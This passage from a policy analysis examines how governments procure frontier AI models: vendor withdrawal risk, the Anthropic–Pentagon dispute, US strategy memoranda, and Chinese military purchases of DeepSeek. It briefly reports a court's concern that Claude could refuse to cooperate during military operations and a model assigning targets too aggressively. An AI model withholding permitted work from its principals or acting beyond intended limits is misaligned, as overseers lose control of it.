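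The argument for B needs a reason to expect withdrawals during crises. One reason is that a developer is most likely to object to how a military uses its model when the military is fighting, and another is that an enemy is most likely to attack the data centres then. But withdrawals can also happen in peacetime. When the US government imposed its export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski write, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. One incident isn't enough to establish whether the annual risk is 2%, but it shows that the risk is above zero and that governments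 as well as companies can cause withdrawals.

### Wanting the best model and control over it

The state in the example would prefer a third option, Model A with a guarantee that nobody can withdraw it, which would be worth the full 95. The guarantee adds 21.9 to A's value for the state but only 1.9 for the company. A state might therefore refuse to sign a contract without a term that a company might give up in negotiation.

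Keeping a replacement ready helps in a similar way, assuming the buyer can switch from A to B immediately if the supplier withdraws A. The table doesn't include the cost of keeping B ready.

| Choice | Expected value to the company | Expected value to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 93.1 | 73.1 |
| Model B alone | 90 | 90 |
| Model A, with B ready to replace it | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Model A, with guaranteed access | 95 | 95 |

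Having B as a replacement adds 1.8 to what the company would get from A alone, so the company will keep B ready only if doing so costs very little. The state gains 21.8 over A alone, and still gains 4.9 if its real alternative is B alone.

The White House asked for all of this in NSPM-11. The memorandum directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. They must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Wei and Shu recommend that a military own the software that connects its models to its operations, including the rules about who approves an action, so that it can swap models without rebuilding everything. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no test of it. Switching would also probably take longer than in the example, because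 users have to learn how the replacement behaves.

The same logic appeared in the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. In September 2026 a US appeals court agreed that it was reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. That theoretical possibility would worry a buyer facing a loss of 1,000, but probably not one facing the loss of a year's subscription.

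Even so, the government has left itself room to choose the better model. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year for needs such as operational imperatives and sharing threat intelligence. In the example, an exception would be for a model worth more than 112. Seventeen former national security officials who asked the court to reconsider its ruling pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

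This does not prove that Pentagon officials were calculating expected losses. A California court found that a parallel designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements about AI policy, a motive the example leaves out. The officials may also have wanted to show other suppliers that they would carry out their threats. Smith observes that contractors often doubt a government's threats because carrying them out would hurt the government too, so a defence department can benefit from penalising a firm now and then.

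### An unusual customer in an ordinary market

Economists have long treated defence as an unusual market. The government is usually the only domestic buyer of major weapons, a situation called monopsony. It often pays for the research and decides who else may buy the product, and it may own the company. There are few sellers because each new weapon costs so much to develop that small producers can't survive. IDA, an American research institute that advises the Pentagon, found that competitions to develop and build a weapons system usually involve two firms and rarely more, and that the contracts often reimburse the winner's costs.

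Prices carry little information in a market like this. Smith reports that suppliers competed for 90% of the Pentagon's contracts in 2021, but those contracts accounted for only 52% of the money. For major weapons systems, the share ranged from 15% to 40%. A buyer with one possible supplier cannot compare offers, and if it cannot measure defence output, it also doesn't know what it got for its money.

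A dominant buyer also shapes the industry. In *Strategic Procurement, Openness and Market Structure*, García-Alonso and Levine model governments that can in effect choose the number and size of domestic arms firms by adjusting the price they pay.

The Pentagon cannot do that to frontier AI developers, which have plenty of other customers, but it can see what those customers pay. Those prices are for ordinary use, however, and are a poor guide to the value of guaranteed access during a war. Such access is what a state cares about most, so part of the old problem returns.

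In an ordinary market, a customer that dislikes the terms goes elsewhere. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that sellers commonly restrict how customers use a technology, and that the Pentagon found another seller in OpenAI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then went further than any ordinary customer could, appearing to threaten to stop the Pentagon's other suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic. Chatham House thought such a ban would be fatal to any company.

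The government influences developers less through how much it buys than through its legal powers and the example it sets. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and that its contract requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems. A bank of the same size could negotiate hard with a supplier, but only the government can declare that supplier a national security risk.

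### Companies that race, and companies that refuse

Developers often behave more like rival states than the contrast so far suggests, because it assumes that companies care only about their own revenue and costs. If a developer expects the company with the best model to win most of the customers, even a small lead over second place is worth a great deal to it, so it has the same reason as an air force to spend heavily on staying ahead.

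Woodward and Rogoyski describe something close to this. They cite the argument in an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, that frontier developers had "no moat", meaning nothing fundamental stopped one from overtaking another. In their view, this has produced an enduring race to be seen as having the leading model. They also cite the research group Epoch AI's estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Developers raise much of the money for this race from investors before they have earned it, so looking like the leader can matter more to them than this year's profit.

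However, the lack of a moat also makes it less likely that one developer will take most of the market. If rivals can catch up within months, no lead lasts long enough to drive them out of business. The Pentagon itself was buying from several developers at once in 2026. Developers do race each other, but several can survive, and most of the companies that buy their models aren't in the race.

Companies can also face disastrous losses. Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in 1971 because of one fixed-price project to develop a civil aircraft engine. A hospital or a payments company might suffer badly if it lost its model for two weeks. If the loss exceeded 155 in the example above, a company would choose Model B for the same reason as the state. Companies also pay for availability. Smith describes how airlines buy "power by the hour", where the manufacturer looks after an engine and is paid only for the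 hours it runs.

Some companies turn down business on principle, as Google did when it let its Project Maven contract lapse. According to Harris and Cho, Anthropic said it wanted limits in its Pentagon contract because it did not believe current frontier models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and because it regarded mass domestic surveillance of Americans as a violation of fundamental rights. A company that only compared revenue with cost would have had trouble justifying a fight with the government over these limits.

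But acting on principle can also help sales. Harris and Cho write that the government's actions made contractors cautious and were followed by a surge in public use of Claude. Anthropic could hardly have known how the public would react, so the surge doesn't show that it refused in order to attract customers. The surge does mean that Anthropic's conduct fits more than one motive, and that the refusal may have cost it less than the value of the lost contract.

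Companies that accept military work also consider more than profit. Bowne's survey also asked AI firms how much they valued contributing to national security, whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, and whether they worried that working with it would harm their image. He concluded that flexible, collaborative and quickly awarded contracts attract AI firms. Those qualities save money and appeal to engineers who want to work closely with the people who use their product.

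### Officials with their own interests

No single person adds up the expected values for a state, so a state does not make decisions the way the example assumes. Smith writes that economists uneasily treat the state both as a rational actor and as an arena in which "warring tribes" fight over money and influence. The army, navy and air force compete for shares of the budget, and all of them compete with the finance ministry. Britain's Ministry of Defence left everyone from the Treasury off its list of 210 people to evacuate to a bunker in a nuclear war.

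Budgets give each military service and government agency a reason to want the newest technology, whether or not the country needs it. Smith writes that in the countries that acquired nuclear weapons, all three services tried to get them. An agency's request for a frontier model may likewise reflect a real threat, a wish to keep up with another agency, or both.

Nearly everyone involved in a project also benefits from being too optimistic about it. Politicians want something to announce, the military wants the weapon, civil servants need to spend their budget, and the company wants the contract. By July 2021, the F-35 fighter programme was eight years late and $165 billion over its original cost estimate. The people who make the promises have often moved on by the time those promises turn out to be wrong. British auditors found that defence projects ran for a median of 77 months, while the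 officials responsible for them stayed for a median of 22.

Fear of blame can look just like concern for national security. Suppose an official has to choose between Models A and B. Nobody will notice that B is slightly worse, but there will be an inquiry if the official picks A and the supplier withdraws it in a crisis. A nervous official therefore chooses B even when the risk is small enough that the state should prefer A. But because Hegseth has threatened the funding of exercises without AI, a commander may also find it safer to adopt a doubtful model than to reject it.

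States often buy old technology, which is the biggest problem for the theory. If relative advantage matters so much to them, they should be the first to get anything new, yet normal British procurement takes seven years on average. Smith explains that replacing an existing type of weapon is easier than switching to a new one because the old type already has many supporters. He cites research that found American defence firms had become less innovative than the rest of the economy since the early 1990s.

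Officials seem to pursue relative advantage much harder when they face an enemy than when they are planning for one. Britain usually meets an "urgent operational requirement", its term for equipment that troops need at once, in less than six months. About a third of the urgent requirements for the fighting in Iraq filled gaps that the Ministry of Defence already knew about but had ranked too low to fund, so it could have acted sooner.

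Companies also have internal politics, and plenty of commercial projects run late, but a company that keeps wasting money eventually runs out of it. A defence ministry can repeat the same mistake until a war exposes it, and the official who made it may have left long before then.

### Which differences survive

The need for guaranteed availability has the best evidence. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone was enough for Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, rival systems that together cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments may also have wanted work for their own industries, but few companies would spend that much to duplicate a service they already received for free. Similarly,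 Smith notes that the world has two producers of large airliners but more than a dozen of fast combat jets, because governments pay to keep their own manufacturers in business.

States and companies also still differ in who bears the harm when a model fails, which explains much of the concern about availability. A hospital may depend on its model as heavily as an army does, but it can usually transfer patients or fall back on paper records, and no enemy is waiting for its system to fail. A state therefore has a stronger reason to care about performance in a crisis, even if its officials mostly measure performance in peacetime. It also has more reason to keep its model's capabilities secret, since a hospital has no opponent that would benefit from knowing what its model can do.

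States care more about staying ahead of rivals than most companies that buy AI do, but they differ less clearly from AI developers in this respect. Even where states and developers seem to behave alike, the stakes differ, because a developer that falls to second place can still make a profit, while a state that falls behind may face a rival willing to attack it.

The other differences are weaker. States may be willing to pay more for a small improvement, but they buy frontier models in a market where commercial customers have already paid for most of the development. They make long commitments to aircraft, ships and suppliers more than to any one model. States also don't tolerate less error than companies in every use, since targeting requires far more accuracy than sorting intercepted messages.

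## What United States strategy orders

American officials have written several of these incentives into policy. Between October 2024 and June 2026, the White House and the Pentagon issued four strategy documents on AI, and all four push agencies to use more of it. They differ in what must happen before an agency may use a model and in how long officials have to act.

### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

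President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Its full title, as given in AGORA's unofficial copy, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, lists three aims: US leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

Some of its orders concerned building better models. Biden gave the Energy Department 180 days to start a pilot project on training frontier-scale models with computers and data in separate places, and he asked White House staff to help speed up permits for data centres. Others concerned testing. Biden made the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the developers' main point of contact and gave it 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. He also told the NSA to develop classified tests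 of how much a model could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear risks.

A companion framework prohibited agencies from using AI in some ways, such as removing human involvement from a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. It labelled other uses high-impact and required agencies to assess the risks before proceeding.

Biden had little chance of carrying this out, because he handed over to Donald Trump on 20 January 2025, two days before even the 90-day orders fell due. NSM-25 then stayed in force for another 16 months under Trump, whose staff came to call it outdated.

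*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a White House fact sheet released with NSM-25's replacement, blamed NSM-25 for ideological mandates and "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The second charge is hard to reconcile with the text of NSM-25, in which Biden told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to simplify their buying so that firms without experienced contracting teams could compete. Maven's reliance on Claude also lasted a year into Trump's second term.

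### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Trump's AI Action Plan covers the whole economy, with sections on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Its defence provisions are a small part of the plan, and they are recommendations without deadlines.

The plan recommends that the Pentagon work out which tasks it could automate, and move each one to AI permanently once the automation works. It proposes a virtual proving ground for testing AI and autonomous systems. It also recommends agreements with cloud companies that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency, a proposal that follows from a state's fear of losing a system just when fighting starts.

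Work on another recommendation, for technical standards for high-security data centres, seems to have moved slowly. Six months after the recommendation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still promising to work with other agencies on them. In June 2026, when the intelligence agencies were already short of chips, Trump ordered a roadmap for commissioning secure facilities.

### Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026

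Hegseth's strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 is the most specific of the four. In it, he committed the department to becoming an "AI-first" force and gave officials deadlines of a week to six months (Department of War, 2026). Most of the effort goes into seven "pace-setting projects".

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology firms look for new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
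| Agent Network | Warfighting | Agents that help commanders manage a battle, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster AI-enabled simulations of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replacing static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Leading American models for three million staff, at all classification levels |
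| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A method for building office agents quickly and securely |

Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Each project had to hold its first demonstration, with real users, by 9 July. Every service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to follow the same model. The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks these projects by speed and impact.

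Some of the goals are easier to check than others. A few hours might be enough to reprogram a jammer against a newly discovered radar, but not to build a missile. The single line on Project Grant is too vague for an outsider to tell whether the project has succeeded.

Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with developers for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The target therefore does not cover models that developers offer only to selected customers. He wanted rapid updates at every level of the force, so the Gemini version that the Pentagon reportedly integrated within four days meets the target only if it also reached the classified networks and the units in the field within 30 days.

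Approvals are one of the main obstacles to that speed, and Hegseth told staff to weigh the risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials who refuse a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth also ordered "reciprocity" for authorities to operate, so that one part of the Pentagon accepts a security approval given by another.

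These measures carry different risks. Reciprocity saves the Pentagon from repeating work, at least where the two networks are alike. When the board waives a test that nobody has done, the Pentagon saves time but doesn't learn what the test would have shown.

Hegseth accepted that kind of trade in general terms, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a model to pursue what its designers intend, but Hegseth did not define the word and may have meant something looser. His stated worries were that developers had tuned models towards a social ideology or restricted lawful military uses. He ordered benchmarks for objectivity by 9 April and a standard "any lawful use" term in AI contracts by 8 July.

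### NSPM-11

Hegseth's orders bound only the Pentagon. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which applies to the whole national security enterprise. The White House organized its policy under four pillars.

The adoption pillar calls for getting the most advanced frontier models to national security staff "without delay". Under the adaptation pillar, agencies start from commercial or open-source AI, and may customise a model or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The assurance pillar requires agencies to test what they buy, keep it controllable and make sure no vendor can disable it. Under the accountability pillar, they may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are answerable for compliance.

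To speed up adoption, Trump told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to change their procurement so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors. He wanted to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to the national security workforce, but he did not define that gap. An agency could measure it by the age of its models, in which case a month's lag would look small. It could also compare how much work a person gets done with each system, which would count missing features and slow connections. By that measure, the gap might be just as wide after the agency gets a new model.

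Trump also ordered a roadmap to give every part of the enterprise enough computing power. The roadmap should include high-security data centres for next-generation AI systems and a range for testing AI in national security uses.

Eleven of the orders have deadlines. Counted from 5 June, the 90-day deadlines fell on 3 September and the 120-day deadlines on 3 October.

| Due | Order | Lead officials |
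|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Defense secretary |
| 3 September | Write a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, White House budget director |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | Not named |
| 3 September | Draw up the computing roadmap | White House science adviser and budget director |
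| 3 October | Speed up procurement from multiple vendors | Defense secretary, intelligence chiefs |
| 3 October | Form partnerships to protect developers' technology | Defense and energy secretaries, director of national intelligence, NSA director |
| 3 October | Start joint exchanges of data and models | Same as above |
| 3 October | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the federal personnel office |
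| 3 October | Create an AI training curriculum | Director of national intelligence, defense secretary |
| 3 October | Write a strategy for AI risk, with baseline security practices | Director of national intelligence, defense secretary, NSA director |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Defense secretary through the NSA director, director of national intelligence |

By early December there was little public evidence that officials had completed any of the eleven. This does not show that they were late, because the annex is secret, White House officials review the risk strategy and the testing methods before publication, and an agency can start a partnership without announcing it.

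However, the procurement work looks unfinished. On 27 October Emil Michael, Hegseth's technology chief, asked an advisory board to study how commercial AI and cloud services could get onto classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. Hegseth had ordered rapid reciprocity in January, but the board will still examine whether a common security approval is feasible, as well as whether purchasing rules support such services.

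### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 drew the most public attention of the eleven. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires the Pentagon to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and to make sure people can intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. It does not ban autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that Trump's demand for annual reviews puts the directive on a fixed review cycle for the first time since it was issued in 2012.

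The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December, three months after the due date, though it may have finished one without releasing it. Meanwhile, it went ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo in which the project's leaders promised to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to begin initial operations by 1 October. The command is mainly about cheap drones rather than frontier models, but the Pentagon may have built much of its organisation for fielding autonomous weapons before outsiders learn how the rules for them have changed.

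People don't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, which makes the revision harder. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions but keep their structure. CSIS would go further and treat the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

The choice matters for frontier models. If a language model ranks possible targets, a person picks one and a separate missile strikes it, the model might well fall outside a definition written for the missile. Under the CSIS approach, the directive's testing requirements could cover the model too.

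Senator Ruben Gallego wanted answers from Hegseth before the revision was finished. His office published six questions, including how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from killing American troops by mistake. He also asked whether the Pentagon had considered that an adversary might deliberately cause an incident to turn host countries against American bases. Congress may write some of the rules itself. A Senate panel has already approved a set, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

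### Does NSPM-11 loosen control or tighten it?

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal also found the memorandum less cautious than NSM-25, but did not share EPIC's alarm. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, by contrast, read it as more cautious. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* was also favourable and presented the orders as modernisation.

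Trump's NSPM-11 is looser than Biden's NSM-25. On the day he signed it, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably removed the framework's list of prohibited uses. He gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy. If that policy contains similar prohibitions, EPIC's charge will look weaker. Until it appears, agencies have Trump's general principles in place of Biden's specific bans. A principle against "unlawful surveillance" adds little, because the law already forbids it.

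NSPM-11 looks careful, though, compared with Hegseth's January memorandum. Hegseth created a board to waive requirements, while Trump ordered standard testing methods, baseline security practices and annual reviews. The passage on autonomous weapons also calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI. These passages support Klare's reading, but they will restrain agencies only if officials write the detailed rules and have the staff to apply them.

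A 14 October report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives some reason for doubt. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four reported that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February. Ten projects is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the tenets were never binding. But the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacant posts, and the new standards will also need staff.

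Other recent policies both add and relax limits on AI. Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI change to a safety-critical function (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). The Department of Homeland Security has revised its policy so that its chief AI officer can grant an exception even for a prohibited use, if the exception is lawful and fits government-wide policy (MeriTalk, *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). Neither policy necessarily results from NSPM-11.

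### GenAI.mil in practice

GenAI.mil is the easiest of Hegseth's seven projects to check. He promised that it would give three million people access to leading models at all classification levels. In May 2026 the Pentagon claimed 1.3 million users, about 43% of that target, and the portal handled only unclassified work.

The portal offered Gemini first, and the Pentagon later added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Staff can therefore use products from three of the leading American developers, but not from Anthropic.

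But more or newer models would not provide the software connections that were missing for the official who did four hours' work in 20 minutes at home.

Hegseth gave every part of the Pentagon 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data and the ways to access its systems, so that developers and AI tools could use them. In October his deputy, Steve Feinberg, was still complaining that outdated classification procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Feinberg has ordered a pilot in which AI tools help officials classify and declassify documents, and he wants a limited version working within 180 days, by early April 2027. The Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper alone.

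The number of users may also be a poor measure of success. Hegseth ordered metrics for both usage and mission impact, and he wants future funding to depend mainly on them. Usage is much easier to measure than mission impact, and offices that require staff to use AI will raise the number of users.

### Adoption or better models?

Most of the orders in these documents concern adoption, including those on portals, approvals, procurement, data catalogues and training courses. Hegseth's phrase "AI-enabled capability development" refers to using AI to create weapons and other military capabilities, not making the models more capable.

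Few passages would help advance the frontier. One was the Energy Department's pilot in NSM-25, which dealt directly with training at frontier scale. The Action Plan's wider proposals on research and data centres would also help developers, though their purpose was mostly economic. Hegseth promised "substantial resources" for computing, but planned to take advantage of the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were already putting into American AI.

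Besides research on reliability and control, NSPM-11 offers companies joint security research they could not do alone. Agencies may also develop AI themselves when no commercial product is suitable. Trump directed the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, an AI programme for science, to work on national security as well. The strategy still relies on private companies to train frontier models with their own money.

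### The money

None of the four documents gives a total cost for its plans. Hegseth named three sources of money for the Pentagon: the existing AI programmes of the services and agencies, the One Big Beautiful Bill (the tax and spending law of July 2025), and a central reserve of funds withheld from other budgets.

Totals for defence AI depend heavily on what they include. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, where software is only part of the price. Its July 2025 contracts with four frontier developers allow up to $800 million in total, which would equal only about 6% of that request even if the Pentagon spent it all in one year. A total for AI and autonomy could therefore grow by billions without any increase in spending on frontier models. It could also leave out secret spending, such as the $9 billion the White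 House approved for the spy agencies' computing equipment.

Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026. As National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line, but the House had no such provision. An authorisation act sets policy and spending limits, while the money comes from separate appropriations.

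The leaders of the autonomous warfare project wrote in their November memo that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, Vincent reported. That may be enough to start the new command, but it would not fund the computing centres in Trump's roadmap, which he made subject to available appropriations.

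## What China, Europe and other states seek

China, like the United States, relies on companies to build its best AI models. Most other countries have no company near the frontier, so their governments must use foreign models or weaker domestic ones. Many of these governments care more about keeping access to a model than about having the best one.

### Intelligentized warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides its modernisation into three stages. Mechanization brings in advanced machinery, informatization adds networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI and other emerging technologies (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, *China's Military AI Wish List*, 2026). The PLA is now working on the second and third stages together.

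"Intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) is war between forces that have reached the third stage. The Chinese government's English translations sometimes call it "intelligent warfare". The government was already preparing for this kind of war in 2019, when its defence white paper described it as on the horizon.

PLA doctrine treats an enemy force as a connected system, which China can paralyse by striking its most important parts. Suppose an enemy fleet shares its radar picture through a single relay aircraft. Software might identify that aircraft by comparing radio signals with satellite images. If the PLA then jams the aircraft or shoots it down, every ship loses the shared picture without being hit.

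The PLA also has its own reason for wanting AI that helps commanders make decisions. According to Probasco and colleagues, it doesn't fully trust its officers' judgement and hopes the AI will compensate.

Much of this work does not need a frontier model. Picking out a submarine in sonar recordings, for example, requires specialised software. A language model is more useful for the PLA's broader ambitions, such as predicting unrest or political tension from news reports and social media.

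### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its defence and civilian economies so that each can use the other's technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence plans.

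Under Xi, the Chinese government wants civilian technology to reach the PLA. It also wants private firms to compete for defence contracts, because the state-owned arms makers have long been inefficient. McFaul and colleagues judge that the government's procurement reforms have had mixed success. Officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public, but their aims have not changed much.

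China and the Pentagon both want commercial technology and new suppliers, but they differ more in how easily a company can refuse them. Anthropic could challenge the US government in court. A Chinese developer would have much less chance of resisting in public, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

### The five-year plan and AI Plus

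In its October 2025 recommendations for China's 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and of forces to counter them. It also called for a stronger "integrated national strategic system", the phrase Chinese officials use for the goal of military-civil fusion.

The same recommendations call for full implementation of AI Plus, a programme that the State Council, China's cabinet, launched in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and government. The State Council wants penetration of the newest smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also asked for better foundation models but set no date for overtaking American ones.

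The security parts of AI Plus are mostly domestic, covering disaster warnings, policing, online governance and the risks of unreliable models. In one line, the government asks officials to get better at using AI to protect national security, but AI Plus is not a plan for arming the PLA. The PLA may still benefit, because it will have more suppliers to choose from if more Chinese companies learn to install AI.

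### Who sells AI to the PLA

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The notices name 1,560 winners. The researchers sorted the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts into three groups.

| Supplier | Known value of contracts | Average contract |
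|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| "Nontraditional vendors" | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

State-owned companies received about 63% of the money in the table. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and military electronics, won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned company. But nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338 organisations and won 764 contracts, the most of any group. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

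A "nontraditional vendor" may still have ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues put a company in this group if it did not report state ownership on its website, and they expect many of these firms to have informal or hidden ties. The leading nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts and has close links to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet.

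All three groups won just over 60% of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for. But each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, which leaves out firms that regularly finish fourth or fifth, so the similar win rates may not mean that private firms now compete on equal terms.

The contracts are small. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million over two years, while the country spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The notices cover drones, virtual reality and logistics software as well as language models. A typical contract would cover only a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

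An earlier CSET study found a similar spread in records from the COVID-19 period, with 119 Chinese military AI contracts divided among 102 vendors.

### DeepSeek in the PLA's requests

A US State Department spokesperson said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Jerusalem Post in October 2025. Purchasing records cannot establish that much, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and a PLA unit can download one and pay another company to install it without signing anything with DeepSeek.

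Many PLA units have asked for DeepSeek by name in procurement notices. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of these notices within six months. Reuters saw a dozen, and only one that named Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. The PLA's purchasing site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so those naming DeepSeek are a tiny share of the total.

Private firms won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau found. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computers built mainly around Huawei's processors. The model itself was free, so the PLA was paying for Chinese hardware to run it.

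McFaul and Bresnick give examples of the tasks involved in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In an August 2025 notice, one unit sought a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another notice was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for one to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

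A March 2025 notice asked for a cyber range on which DeepSeek and other models would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a notice dated 10 July that uses the same two phrases, so the two notices may belong to the same project. Neither notice is evidence that the PLA has used DeepSeek in a real attack.

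The PLA was interested in other Chinese language models before DeepSeek became famous. In October 2024, a unit asked for models from Zhipu, a Beijing developer, to run on a military office network. In January 2026, the PLA wanted servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. Supporting both would let the PLA replace one with the other, much as the Pentagon wants to be able to do with its American suppliers.

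Chinese military researchers disagree about how good DeepSeek's models are. Some praise them for needing less computing power, which would allow them to run on Chinese chips. Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy objected that R1 was too large for small unmanned vehicles. They thought V3 was more compact but reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the full models are the same size, so the researchers may have been thinking of a reduced version of V3, or may have been wrong.

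Other PLA researchers are making small models of their own. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, many of them about training a small model on a large American model's answers. One military intelligence unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified material and wanted a model it could control. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely on military networks. GPT-3.5 was already several generations old when they published the work.

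### From a request to a working weapon

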